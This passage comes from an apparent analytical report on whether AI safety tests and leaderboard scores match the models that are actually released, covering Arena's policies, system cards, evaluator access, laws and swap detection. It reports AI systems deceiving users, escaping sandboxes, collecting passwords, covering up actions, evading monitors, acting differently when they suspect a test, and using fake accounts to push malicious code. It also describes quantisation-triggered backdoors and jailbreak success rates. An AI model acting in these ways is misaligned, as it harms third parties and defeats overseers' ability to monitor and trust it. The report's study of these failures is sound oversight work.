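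Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The clearest case was Qwen's social media posts. After the second kind of training, they beat the untrained model's posts 57.5% of the time, and the rate of disinformation nearly tripled. One post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. El and Zou also tested human participants as well as simulated ones. The human participants saw sales pitches from Llama before and after training, and chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56%).

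The percentages make the increases sound larger than they were. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57% with the first method, but if the model wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, that is about five more misleading pitches. Qwen's pitches also won almost no more often than before, so a higher win rate can't explain the extra misrepresentation. Some of it may have come from the retraining itself. El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, and adding models trained on randomly chosen messages would help separate the effect of retraining from the effect of training to win.

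The paper's summary also combines results from different runs. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these results come from different training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The summary's election figures likewise pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

Training a model to win an audience does not always increase disinformation. Llama's social media posts won more often after training, yet disinformation fell by 15% with one training method and 29% with the other.

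The tasks in this experiment were all forms of persuasion, where exaggeration has an obvious benefit. False answers to the coding and puzzle questions common on Arena are often easier to catch. The experiment shows that training for approval can increase deception without anyone intending it, but it provides little evidence of how large the effect would be in a big chatbot that a developer also trains for honesty and safety.

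If safety traits tend to rise and fall together, damage to one could signal damage to the others. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) offers some evidence that they do, from tests of 24 leading models in 904 scenarios covering honesty, manipulation, scheming and other behaviour. A statistical analysis found a general factor, meaning that models that behaved well in one respect tended to behave well in others. But a pattern across different companies' models doesn't show that changing one trait in a single model will change the rest, and in Grok 4.20 the traits moved in opposite directions.

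### Arena's Alignment Index

On 8 October 2026, Arena introduced the Alignment Index, a leaderboard that ranks models by misconduct instead of popularity. It uses real sessions in which people gave tasks to AI agents. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), it measures unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. The last presumably means that an agent claims to have finished work it has not done.

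Comparing the Index with Arena's text ranking could help show whether voters' favourites behave worse, but a mismatch would be hard to interpret because the text ranking comes from chat and the Index from agents at work. Agent Arena, a ranking that Arena launched in June 2026, would make a closer comparison. It also uses agent sessions, and it takes account of users' reactions, such as whether they download the agent's files or express disapproval.

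The three failures also leave out much of what went wrong with GPT-4o and Grok 4.1. An agent could stay within its permissions, report its work honestly, and still agree with every mistaken opinion its user held. In July 2026, Arena added a ranking by factual accuracy, which covers part of this gap.

Scores taken from real sessions depend heavily on how Arena defines a failure, and Arena had to correct two of its other agent scores within days of launching the Index. The steerability score had measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. The score for recovering from command-line errors had relied on simple rules that flagged some correct actions as failures and missed some real errors. After Arena replaced the rules with an AI judge and changed the scoring, many models moved. Deciding whether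 an agent deceived its user is harder than deciding whether a command failed, so small differences on the Index deserve caution.

### When the tuned variant never ships

Meta's experimental Maverick could not harm many people directly, since Meta never released it. The risk was that people would use it to draw conclusions about the released Maverick. For instance, a researcher who used the experimental model's Arena conversations to see how readily Llama 4 refused dangerous requests would have been studying a different model from the one Meta released.

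Anyone who judged the released model's safety by the experimental version could have overestimated or underestimated it. If tuning for votes had made the experimental version more compliant, the released model would have seemed less cautious than it was. If Meta had instead taught the experimental version to refuse more gracefully, the released model would have seemed better behaved than it was. The error could be large, judging by how much GPT-4o and Grok changed between released versions.

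The most direct approach would be to run the same safety tests on both versions of Maverick, which Meta could easily do. Outsiders have the weights of only the released version, but they could give it the prompts from the 2,000 or so battles that Arena published and compare its answers with those of the Arena version. This would probably reveal a difference in sycophancy if many of the prompts contained a user's opinion. It would be less informative about refusals, because at the average rate in Pasch's data, 2,000 answers would include only about 53 ethical refusals, enough to detect a large difference between the two versions but not a modest one.

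## Do published safety tests describe the model people use?

The safety results in a system card often come from several versions of a model. A developer may run some tests on the final weights, others on an earlier checkpoint, and others on a version it never trained to refuse. Most of these differences have a good reason, and developers usually disclose them. Meta, by contrast, mentioned only in the small print that the Arena score it publicised for Maverick came from a different version. But even with disclosure, a reader can't assume that every result in a card applies to the released model, which may also change after the card comes out.

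### Why test a version that nobody will use?

One reason is that trials with human experts can take weeks, and training may continue until shortly before launch. A developer that waited for the final weights would have to delay the launch or skip the slower tests.

The other reason is that refusals hide what a model can do. When a model refuses to discuss a dangerous virus, testers learn little about what information it could provide, and someone may later find a way past the refusal. Developers therefore also test a version that hasn't been trained to refuse, which Anthropic calls "helpful-only".

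The word "safeguards" can mean refusal training, which changes a model's weights, or filters, which a developer can switch off without changing the weights. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes both Mythos 5.1 and the helpful-only version as having no safeguards. Mythos 5.1 lacks some of Fable 5.1's filters, but it can still refuse. Anthropic took several biology and chemistry scores from the helpful-only version because refusals would have lowered them.

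| Version tested | What a result supports about the released model | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights with the released filters and system prompt | Its behaviour at launch on prompts like those tested | Later changes |
| Final weights without filters | What it would do for someone who got past the filters | How often the filters work |
| Earlier checkpoint | A rough estimate of ability and behaviour | The effect of later training, in either direction |
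| Helpful-only version | Roughly how much help someone could get by defeating its refusals | How often it refuses |

### What developers disclose in their cards

Anthropic sells one set of weights as two products. Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, is for general use and has filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5 lacks the relevant filters, and only vetted partners can use it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, the tests used the final versions unless otherwise noted, and each section names the product tested.

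The main exceptions concern biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic used an earlier, helpful-only version for three kinds of test: experts' attempts to get dangerous help from it, trials that measured how much it helped people, and automated tests on known biological weapons. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that it had not directly compared this version with the final Mythos 5 but expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. That is plausible if the later training added little scientific knowledge, but Anthropic could easily have checked by running both versions on questions that neither refuses.

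Tests of a helpful-only version can also underestimate a model's ability. Anthropic's version still tended to consider refusing, or to do worse than it could, on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic thought this made no significant difference to its conclusions. One of those conclusions was that Mythos 5 fell short of Anthropic's threshold for helping to create novel weapons. Anthropic called this a much less clear judgment than for earlier models, so even a small underestimate matters more here.

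Readers may have to read beyond a card's summary to learn which version a score belongs to. In the September card, Anthropic began its summary of catastrophic risks by saying it had run all the evaluations in the section on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it said that several of the biology and chemistry scores came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot.

Results from two versions can also complement each other. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tested whether the model could run an online influence campaign on its own. The helpful-only version fell well short of the ability needed, and the fully trained version refused to take part. The released model therefore probably could not have run such a campaign even if it had been willing.

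Opus 5 also handled harmful requests better on claude.ai than through the API with no system prompt, because the claude.ai system prompt contains safety instructions. Customers who build their own products on the API get the same weights without those instructions. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by updating the claude.ai system prompt, so the problem may persist in other companies' products unless they write similar instructions.

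OpenAI's system card for o3-mini, from January 2025, also reported results from more than one checkpoint. OpenAI used a near-final checkpoint for expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and two persuasion tests with human participants, and the launched model for the other evaluations. It described the later changes as small post-training improvements and judged that the earlier results still held.

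For gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from August 2025, OpenAI tested a version meant to be more dangerous than the one it released. Because anyone can retrain open weights, OpenAI retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It reported that even this version stayed below its threshold for "High" capability. For an open model, this test is more informative than a count of refusals, because users can train the refusals away. But the result depends on how well OpenAI retrained the model, and an attacker might do better.

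Meta did nearly the opposite with Llama 4, whose model card describes safety tests of systems that combined the models with Meta's own filters. Those filters are separate downloads, and users can run the weights without them. These tests are therefore weak evidence about the models without filters, which is how many hobbyists run them at home.

The main problem with Google and xAI in 2025 was that they published model cards weeks after releasing the models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model on 25 March and published its card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published its card in late August. During those weeks, people were using models with no published safety card. xAI's later cards, for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, were more specific about which mode had produced the results.

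### What outside evaluators receive

Independent testers usually get access shortly before a launch, and they can test only the version the developer supplies. Anthropic gives outside evaluators versions with refusal training, versions without it, or both.

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of advanced AI agents. METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Claude Mythos 5 through the API. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early checkpoint of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR could not establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities, and wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

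The early checkpoint may be a weak baseline, because Mythos Preview improved after launch. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a newer checkpoint about a month after the launch. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer checkpoint outperformed the earlier one. It completed a simulated cyberattack called "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before, in three of 10 attempts. Some of Mythos 5's lead in METR's tests may therefore be progress that Mythos Preview had already made. AISI's result also shows that a test of "Mythos Preview" in April could understate what a model with that name could do in May.

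METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.2 has a similar limit. Anthropic released the model on 9 November 2026, but the observations that METR (2026) published that day dated from 23 September and concerned a snapshot it called "Model 3 Early" in another report. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. An early snapshot is weak evidence of what a model can't do, since seven more weeks of work could add abilities. METR directed readers to a later assessment of Anthropic's research, which drew on much more internal information.

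An early snapshot can also make a model look worse than the released version. In 2025, Apollo Research, an independent organisation that tests models for deception, found so much scheming in an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 that it advised against releasing that version. Anthropic, the model's developer, published this advice in its system card and wrote that it had largely fixed the underlying problems in later training.

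Mythos Preview followed the same pattern. According to *Overview*, an independent summary of its system card, earlier versions escaped from sandboxes (isolated test environments), collected passwords and covered up their actions. The final version did these things much less often. UK AISI used pre-release snapshots of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 to test whether models would sabotage safety research. If training can change behaviour this much before launch, a sabotage rate measured in a snapshot is only a rough estimate of the released model's rate.

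AISI also tests final models with their filters off, and one such test caused real harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the model internet access and ran it without the cybersecurity filters used in general releases. In nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

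Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) notes that switching off the filters is standard in cybersecurity tests. The incident is fairly direct evidence of the risk when partners use Mythos 5 without those filters. It is weaker evidence about Fable 5, whose filters should have detected the hacking and stopped it. But Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, so similar recklessness could appear in work that the filters don't cover.

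AISI did not test every version. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it, the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes the wider project and examines how easily a monitoring system can catch an AI agent misbehaving. In one experiment, AISI instructed models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with below 15% for earlier models.

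The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (45% of the remaining 36%). The 45% is the better estimate of how often the model can escape unnoticed once someone has persuaded it to try, while the 16% is closer to what happened when AISI simply asked. The high refusal rate suggests that AISI had a version without filters rather than a helpful-only one.

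Neither percentage applies directly to Fable 5.2, the version for the general public. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity filters that might block such an attempt. The final weights may also differ from those of the pre-release version.

### How a model changes after its safety tests

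Even a test of the exact version released on launch day can go out of date. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology argues that pre-release testing is necessary but can't be the main means of control. It calls for more emphasis on gradual releases, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. The UK government says AISI tests models before and after deployment.

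A few lines of system prompt can change a model's behaviour. On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on X praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update, active for 16 hours, to the software that prepared the model's instructions. One instruction described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it echoed extremist posts. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model, and removed the code. It ran experiments to find the lines responsible but did not publish any rates. Testing the same weights with the previous system prompt would not have revealed the problem.

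Faults in the serving software can degrade a model without anyone intending a change. In September 2025, Anthropic reported three such faults that had overlapped during August and early September. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers raised that to 16% in the worst hour. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third sometimes caused the software to exclude the most probable next word.

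Anthropic's usual tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. Its account included no measurements of refusals or honesty, so the effect of the faults on safety is unknown.

Developers can also replace a model without changing the name that customers use. In May 2025, Google redirected requests for the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro dated 25 March to a new version dated 6 May. Google announced the change in a blog post, but customers who missed the post could reasonably believe they were still using the March version. OpenAI expected the changes in its flattering GPT-4o update to be subtle, so it did not announce them. It later withdrew the update.

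Such updates can greatly change how often a model refuses. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou put 100 sensitive questions to two versions of GPT-4. The March 2023 version answered 21% of them directly, and the June version answered 5%. When the researchers added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat refusals, the rates were 78% and 31%. The June version was safer by this measure, but GPT-3.5 changed in the other direction, answering 2% of the questions without a jailbreak in March and 8% in June. A customer who knew only that OpenAI had updated a model could not have predicted whether it would refuse more or less often.

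Routing can give a customer a different model for a single request. When Fable 5's filters detect a sensitive topic in Anthropic's own apps, the most recent Claude Opus model answers instead, and the app tells the user. Anthropic blocks such requests by default when they come through the API, though a developer can choose to have another model answer. At launch, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions on average included an answer from Opus 4.8.

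Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, and far worse than Mythos 5, because its filters pass most of that work to Opus 4.8. Fable 5's safety results on dangerous topics therefore depend partly on a second model. Anthropic sends these requests to the latest Opus model, so each new Opus release can change the results even if Fable's weights and name stay the same.

The filters can change quickly. Two days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic revised its safeguard against requests for help with building advanced language models so that it also passed requests to an Opus model. Anthropic updated the system card the same day and listed the change at the front.

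Quantisation can also affect safety, though storing the weights at moderately lower precision seems to do little harm. In *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), Hong, Duan and colleagues tested compressed open models on eight measures, including toxicity, privacy and fairness. Models stored at 4 bits per number behaved much like the originals, and some improved on fairness or ethics. Models stored at 3 bits were markedly less trustworthy. A safety test of the original weights is therefore reasonable evidence about a good 4-bit copy but poor evidence about a 3-bit one.

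That reassurance holds only if nobody has tampered with the weights. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira and colleagues trained models that seemed normal at full precision, but once a user quantised them, some wrote insecure code and others inserted a brand name into their answers. Anyone who tested only the published full-precision file would have missed this.

### When a model suspects a test

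Even if the tested and shipped models are identical, the model may behave differently when it suspects a test. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, 凤凰网 reported. A model can consider this without acting on it, so Anthropic also checked the model's internal activity for signs that such suspicions had shaped a concrete choice. It found them in 43% of the conversations in an automated audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema credits Anthropic with acknowledging that this lowers its confidence in the model's safety, but objects that it gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. Three months earlier, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had listed among its limitations that awareness of tests "may be more prevalent than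 we believe". This uncertainty affects how to read the incident with Mythos 5. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because training improved or because the models recognised the test, XenoSpectrum reported. If they recognised it, their good behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use.

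## What do leaderboards, laws and auditors require?

Arena now requires some developers to confirm in writing that the model they submit is the one they will release. Few other rules address the problem so directly. Most laws on advanced AI require developers to publish test results but leave them largely free to choose which version to test.

### Arena's rules before Llama 4

LMSYS published its first leaderboard policy in March 2024. In the May version, LMSYS (2024) promised to list only models that outsiders could use through downloadable weights, an API or a public service. Developers could also test unreleased models under anonymous labels. LMSYS would give the developer the rating and a sample of up to 20% of the votes, then take the model off the site. The developer could withdraw a model before the test was complete.

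If a developer released a model during a test, LMSYS would immediately start treating it as a public model. This relied on the released model being the one tested, which the policy did not require the developer to confirm.

The rule on public access should have kept the experimental Maverick off the leaderboard in April 2025, unless Meta was offering that version in one of its own apps.

### What Arena changed in 2025

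In its statement on Llama 4, which Willison reproduced, Arena promised to update its policies in support of "fair, reproducible evaluations". The next version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* from mid-2025, explicitly allowed developers to test several variants before release. In it, LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models and, from 1 July 2025, all the votes behind the public leaderboard.

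Under the same policy, a company running a third-party endpoint had to disclose which models it used and keep the endpoint unchanged while it was on the leaderboard. LMArena set no such rule for a developer's own endpoint, although OpenAI had switched "GPT-4" to a new version in 2023 while Arena was collecting votes on it.

On 18 September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" tag for scores that include votes from before a model's release. The rule is broader than the "provisional" label Arena first planned, because it applies even if the developer tested only one variant. It is also vaguer, because the tag stays until there are "enough fresh votes" and Arena doesn't say how many.

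The tag indicates that a score may include some luck, but it doesn't show how many variants the developer tested or whether the released model is the one that received the early votes. If a different model received those votes and Arena still counts them, the score will be an average of two models.

### The written promise

By 30 April 2026, Arena had added a way for a developer to get a score published shortly before a model's general release. Arena set four main conditions:

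- The developer makes the model available in Arena's ordinary one-model chat at the time of the early release.
- It announces publicly that general release will follow within two weeks of the score.
- It confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release.
- It gives Arena access to the model for at least 30 days.

If the released version turns out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can evaluate it again. The policy does not specify who would determine whether the versions differ, or how.

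The promise is still an improvement on 2025, when Arena could complain only that Meta had interpreted its policy differently and should have been clearer. A developer that did the same thing through the early-release route today would have made a false written statement. But Arena does not commit to publishing these statements, and the penalty comes late. Maverick's second place made news on the day it launched, and the released version was not ranked separately until about a week later. A developer that lost its place after a week would already have had most of the publicity.

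The promise also covers only early releases. More commonly, a developer might test several variants under codenames and then release one of them. According to its FAQ, Arena then adds "that particular model's score" to the leaderboard under the official name. The policy does not require written confirmation here, even though a developer with 27 variants could more easily mix them up than a developer with one.

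The April text also let a developer choose the system prompt for a public model, so a developer could have served Arena's voters the released weights with instructions that its API customers did not get. As of late October 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer includes this permission, but it does not ban the practice or specify who writes the prompt. It is still unclear whether two models with the same weights and different system prompts would count as "identical".

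Under the October text, Arena now lists only "first-party foundation models", which appears to rule out the third-party endpoints it accepted in 2025. Arena also requires models to be available worldwide.

Developers have much more control over anonymous tests than over public ones. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it won't stop, and it publishes the score whatever the result. A developer can withdraw an anonymous model at any time, and Arena reports the result only to the developer, so outsiders still can't see the scores of the variants that lost. Arena considers a rating stable after as few as 1,000 votes. With that many votes each, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high by the formula given earlier.

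The policy requires a developer to keep a listed model's API available for 30 days after launch, but it does not require the model to stay unchanged during that time or afterwards.

### How Arena applies its rules

Arena's changelog has one clear example of the company discarding votes. On 12 July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on its Code, Vision, Document and Search leaderboards, using only votes from 1 July onwards. It had added the model to those leaderboards between 10 and 15 June. Arena gave no reason for dropping the earlier votes, and the changelog entry did not mention the Text leaderboard, which had listed the model since 10 June.

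Discarding old votes is the right remedy when the system behind a name has changed, but without a stated reason, readers can't tell whether that happened here.

Arena more often deals with different versions of a model by giving them distinct names. In December 2025 it renamed "grok-4-fast" to "grok-4-fast-chat", a day after listing a separate reasoning version. In June 2026 it removed "qwen3.7-plus-preview" from the Vision leaderboard and added "qwen3.7-plus" on the same day, so the preview's score did not carry over to the released model. Arena adds "codex-harness" after the names of models that ran inside OpenAI's coding software.

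A model's name can also move from one version to another. In March 2026, Arena added a date to the name of an older version of the image generator "grok-imagine-image" and gave the undated name to the latest version. Anyone who noted the model's score in February would have found a different version under the same name a month later.

Some entries still have names like the one that caused the trouble with Maverick. Between October 2025 and March 2026, Arena added several Amazon models called "amazon-nova-experimental-chat" to its Text leaderboard, each with a date in its name. The names alone don't show that the models were unavailable to the public, but the changelog does not record how each one met the rule on public access, so a reader would have to ask Amazon.

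### Arena's income from the developers it ranks

In 2024, LMSYS wrote that the project's only funding was gifts of money, cloud credits and API credits, with "no strings attached". When the project became a company, LMArena pledged that the leaderboard would never be biased for or against any provider.

Arena began selling evaluations in September 2025. Its customers include businesses and the developers whose models it ranks. They get detailed results from Arena's voters, samples of the feedback and agreed delivery times. The Next Web reported that sales were running at $30 million a year by December. In June 2026, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, put the figure at $100 million in *$100M in eight months*. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

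LMArena addressed the conflict of interest when it launched the service. It promised to evaluate every model by the same method regardless of commercial interest, to keep a sizable share of its traffic for public and open models, and to offer flexible prices to nonprofits and makers of open-weight models.

Voters don't know which model wrote which answer, which offers some protection. But Arena's staff decide how often each model appears, which votes to discard, and whether a released model differs from the tested one. If they decide that it differs, they could have to remove a paying customer's model from the leaderboard in the week of its launch. The customer could quickly respond by using Arena's service less, which would reduce Arena's income because that income depends on usage. The Next Web reports that Arena's chief executive acknowledges the income is not recurring.

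There is no public evidence that Arena has favoured a customer. Outsiders could check this more easily if they had all the votes, which LMArena promised in mid-2025 to release. In its 2026 policies, Arena promises only "a fraction of the data", but it still maintains that anyone can audit the leaderboard with what it releases.

### How other benchmark operators handle unreleased systems

MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons, mainly compares how fast different computers run AI models. Its rules divide them into three categories. Customers can already buy or rent "Available" systems. "Preview" systems must become available by a later deadline. The third category is for research, development and internal systems.

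MLCommons requires a company that enters a Preview system to submit it again as an Available one, with performance at least as good, allowing for noise. Otherwise, MLCommons marks the original result as invalid. Competitors also review one another's submissions before publication. The resubmission rule is stronger than Arena's written promise because the company has to reproduce its result with the product customers can buy. Arena could adopt a similar rule by scoring the released model on new votes alone and withdrawing the early score if the two scores were too far apart.

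Artificial Analysis runs its own tests of models through accounts that developers can't recognise as belonging to it. Its founders, George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith, described this "mystery shopper" policy in an interview with the podcast Latent Space. The policy makes it hard for a developer to give the tester a better model than it gives everyone else. It works only after release, and the company still has to decide what difference between two sets of results is too large to be chance.

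When o3 changed, ARC Prize relied on what OpenAI told it and on its own measurements. Epoch AI also runs many tests itself and publishes logs from them, but its index would not distinguish two configurations released under the same name on the same day.

### What the laws require

The main laws on advanced AI address catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons. They would not have covered Maverick's Arena score, which measured how much people liked its answers. The closest legal remedy is ordinary consumer protection law, such as Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive commercial practices in any industry. A regulator would have to show that Meta's announcement was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to their choice, and Meta could respond that the announcement mentioned an "experimental chat version".

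The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most detailed rules on model versions in safety tests. Signing the code is voluntary and is one way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta declined to sign.

| Rule | Duty concerning versions | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety chapter, Measures 3.5, 7.1 and 7.6 | Describe each version on the market, update the report after material changes, and give outside evaluators access to the most capable released version | The EU's AI Office | Under Article 101 of the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
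| California's SB 53, section 22757.12(c) | Publish a report for each new or substantially modified model | The state's attorney general, after the fact | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's after amendment | A new state office and the attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Measure 7.1 of the code requires developers to explain, in their reports to the AI Office, how the model versions they offer differ in risks and safeguards. Measure 7.6 covers later changes, including further post-training, new tools and more computing power at the time of use. Developers that deliberately make a material change must update the report before offering the changed model.

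Measure 3.5 also gives outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. The code therefore doesn't require developers to run every test on the final weights, but they must explain how the different versions are related. The AI Office can ask for documents and test a model itself under Articles 91 and 92 of the Act. Developers send the full reports only to the AI Office, so the public sees much less.

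California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires reports from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest of these developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which they can do in a system card. A "substantially modified" model needs a new report, but the law does not define the term, so developers have to judge which updates qualify. A change to a filter or a system prompt might not count, even if it changes how the model responds to dangerous requests.

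Section 22757.12(e) of the same law may be more useful. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that presented an earlier checkpoint's results as the released model's could break this rule if the difference mattered. Disclosing the tested version in a footnote would probably protect the developer.

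New York's legislature passed a stricter rule in June 2025. Its version of the RAISE Act would have required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Repeating a test properly requires knowing which version of the model the developer used, so these records could have exposed a mismatch with the released version. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

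The US government has relied on voluntary access. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a developer has to release the version the government examined, or report what it changed between the examination and release.

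Three proposals in Congress would go further and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None had become law by early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

Whether the released model is the same version that was tested would matter more under an approval system than under today's reporting rules. If a developer could keep training a model after approval, the government might have approved a version that nobody would ever use. But requiring new approval after every small change would delay security fixes and corrections to bad behaviour, so a regulator would have to decide which changes a developer could make without it. The evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI Act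 would be better placed to notice changes than an agency that received one copy for testing.

### Independent audits

An auditor with access to a company's internal systems could check things that Arena and most outside testers can't. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to verify developers' claims about safety and security. It defines four levels of assurance. The first is an audit of particular systems over a limited period, and the fourth involves continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for developers of advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

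To check a safety result, an auditor could ask for the test record, identify the checkpoint that was tested, and compare its weights with those of the model served to customers. The auditor would also need to compare the system prompts, filters and serving software. If anything differed, the developer could explain the change or repeat the test. Such an audit would have easily caught a case like Maverick's, even if the developer had disclosed nothing.

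A limited audit mostly covers the version in use at the time. The Claude Code changes in the spring of 2026 came within about six weeks, and an audit in February would have missed all of them. Continuous checks would address this, but they require much deeper access to a company's systems, and developers have reason to worry about leaks of their weights and methods. The proposal is voluntary unless a government or a large customer makes audits a condition of doing business. Until then, a developer that fails or refuses an audit mainly risks its reputation.

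## Can an outsider detect that a model has been swapped?

An outsider can often detect that an endpoint is serving the wrong model if they have a trustworthy source of the right model's answers. A few hundred queries, costing less than a dollar, will usually expose a complete replacement. An 8-bit copy, a close relative of the model, or a swap that affects only some requests is much harder to detect. Even a clear difference between the two sets of answers doesn't show what caused it.

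### The statistical problem

Because a chatbot's answers vary from run to run, an auditor has to compare the probabilities of answers. Let P(y|x) be the probability that the right model gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y|x) the probability that the endpoint does. The auditor collects answers from both and decides between two hypotheses:

H₀: P(y|x) = Q(y|x) for every prompt x

H₁: P(y|x) ≠ Q(y|x) for some prompts

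An outsider can check for a swap with a two-sample test, which compares the endpoint's answers with reference answers from the right model. The reference answers can come from published weights, an official API, or the same endpoint at an earlier date.

A false alarm means rejecting H₀ when the endpoint serves the claimed model. Auditors often accept a false alarm rate of 5%, at which an auditor who ran the test every hour would get about 440 false alarms a year from a single endpoint that had not swapped its model. Power is the probability of an alarm when the endpoint does differ from the claimed model. More queries raise the power but cost more, and a stricter limit on false alarms lowers it.

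### Simple checks and their weaknesses

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried several obvious checks and found that most miss subtle swaps.

One way to detect a swap is to ask the model what it is. In tests, models gave only their family name and developer, and they answered questions about their size or numerical precision correctly less than 5% of the time. This partly supports how Singh and colleagues attributed Arena's anonymous entries to companies, but such questions could not have distinguished Meta's 27 variants from one another.

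Benchmarks can reveal that a host has swapped in a much weaker model, but not a compressed copy of the same model. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. On GPQA Diamond, the copy scored higher, at 33% to the original's 30%. If the host doesn't disclose the temperature, a tester also can't rule out that setting as the cause of a low score.

Exact matching, by contrast, raises false alarms about honest hosts. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services with randomness switched off, and the answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models.

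The researchers also trained classifiers to recognise a model by its writing style. In earlier research, this method had identified different models with about 98% accuracy. When the classifiers had to distinguish a model from its 8-bit copy, their accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing.

### Measuring the overlap between answers

A more sensitive approach is to compare whole collections of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only text:

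1. Choose 20 to 25 prompts, and collect about 10 answers to each from the reference model and another 10 from the endpoint.
2. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, counting the positions where both have the same token. "Paris is lovely" and "Paris is large" match in two positions out of three.
3. Compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the average similarity within the reference answers, plus the average similarity within the endpoint's answers, minus twice the average similarity between the two groups.
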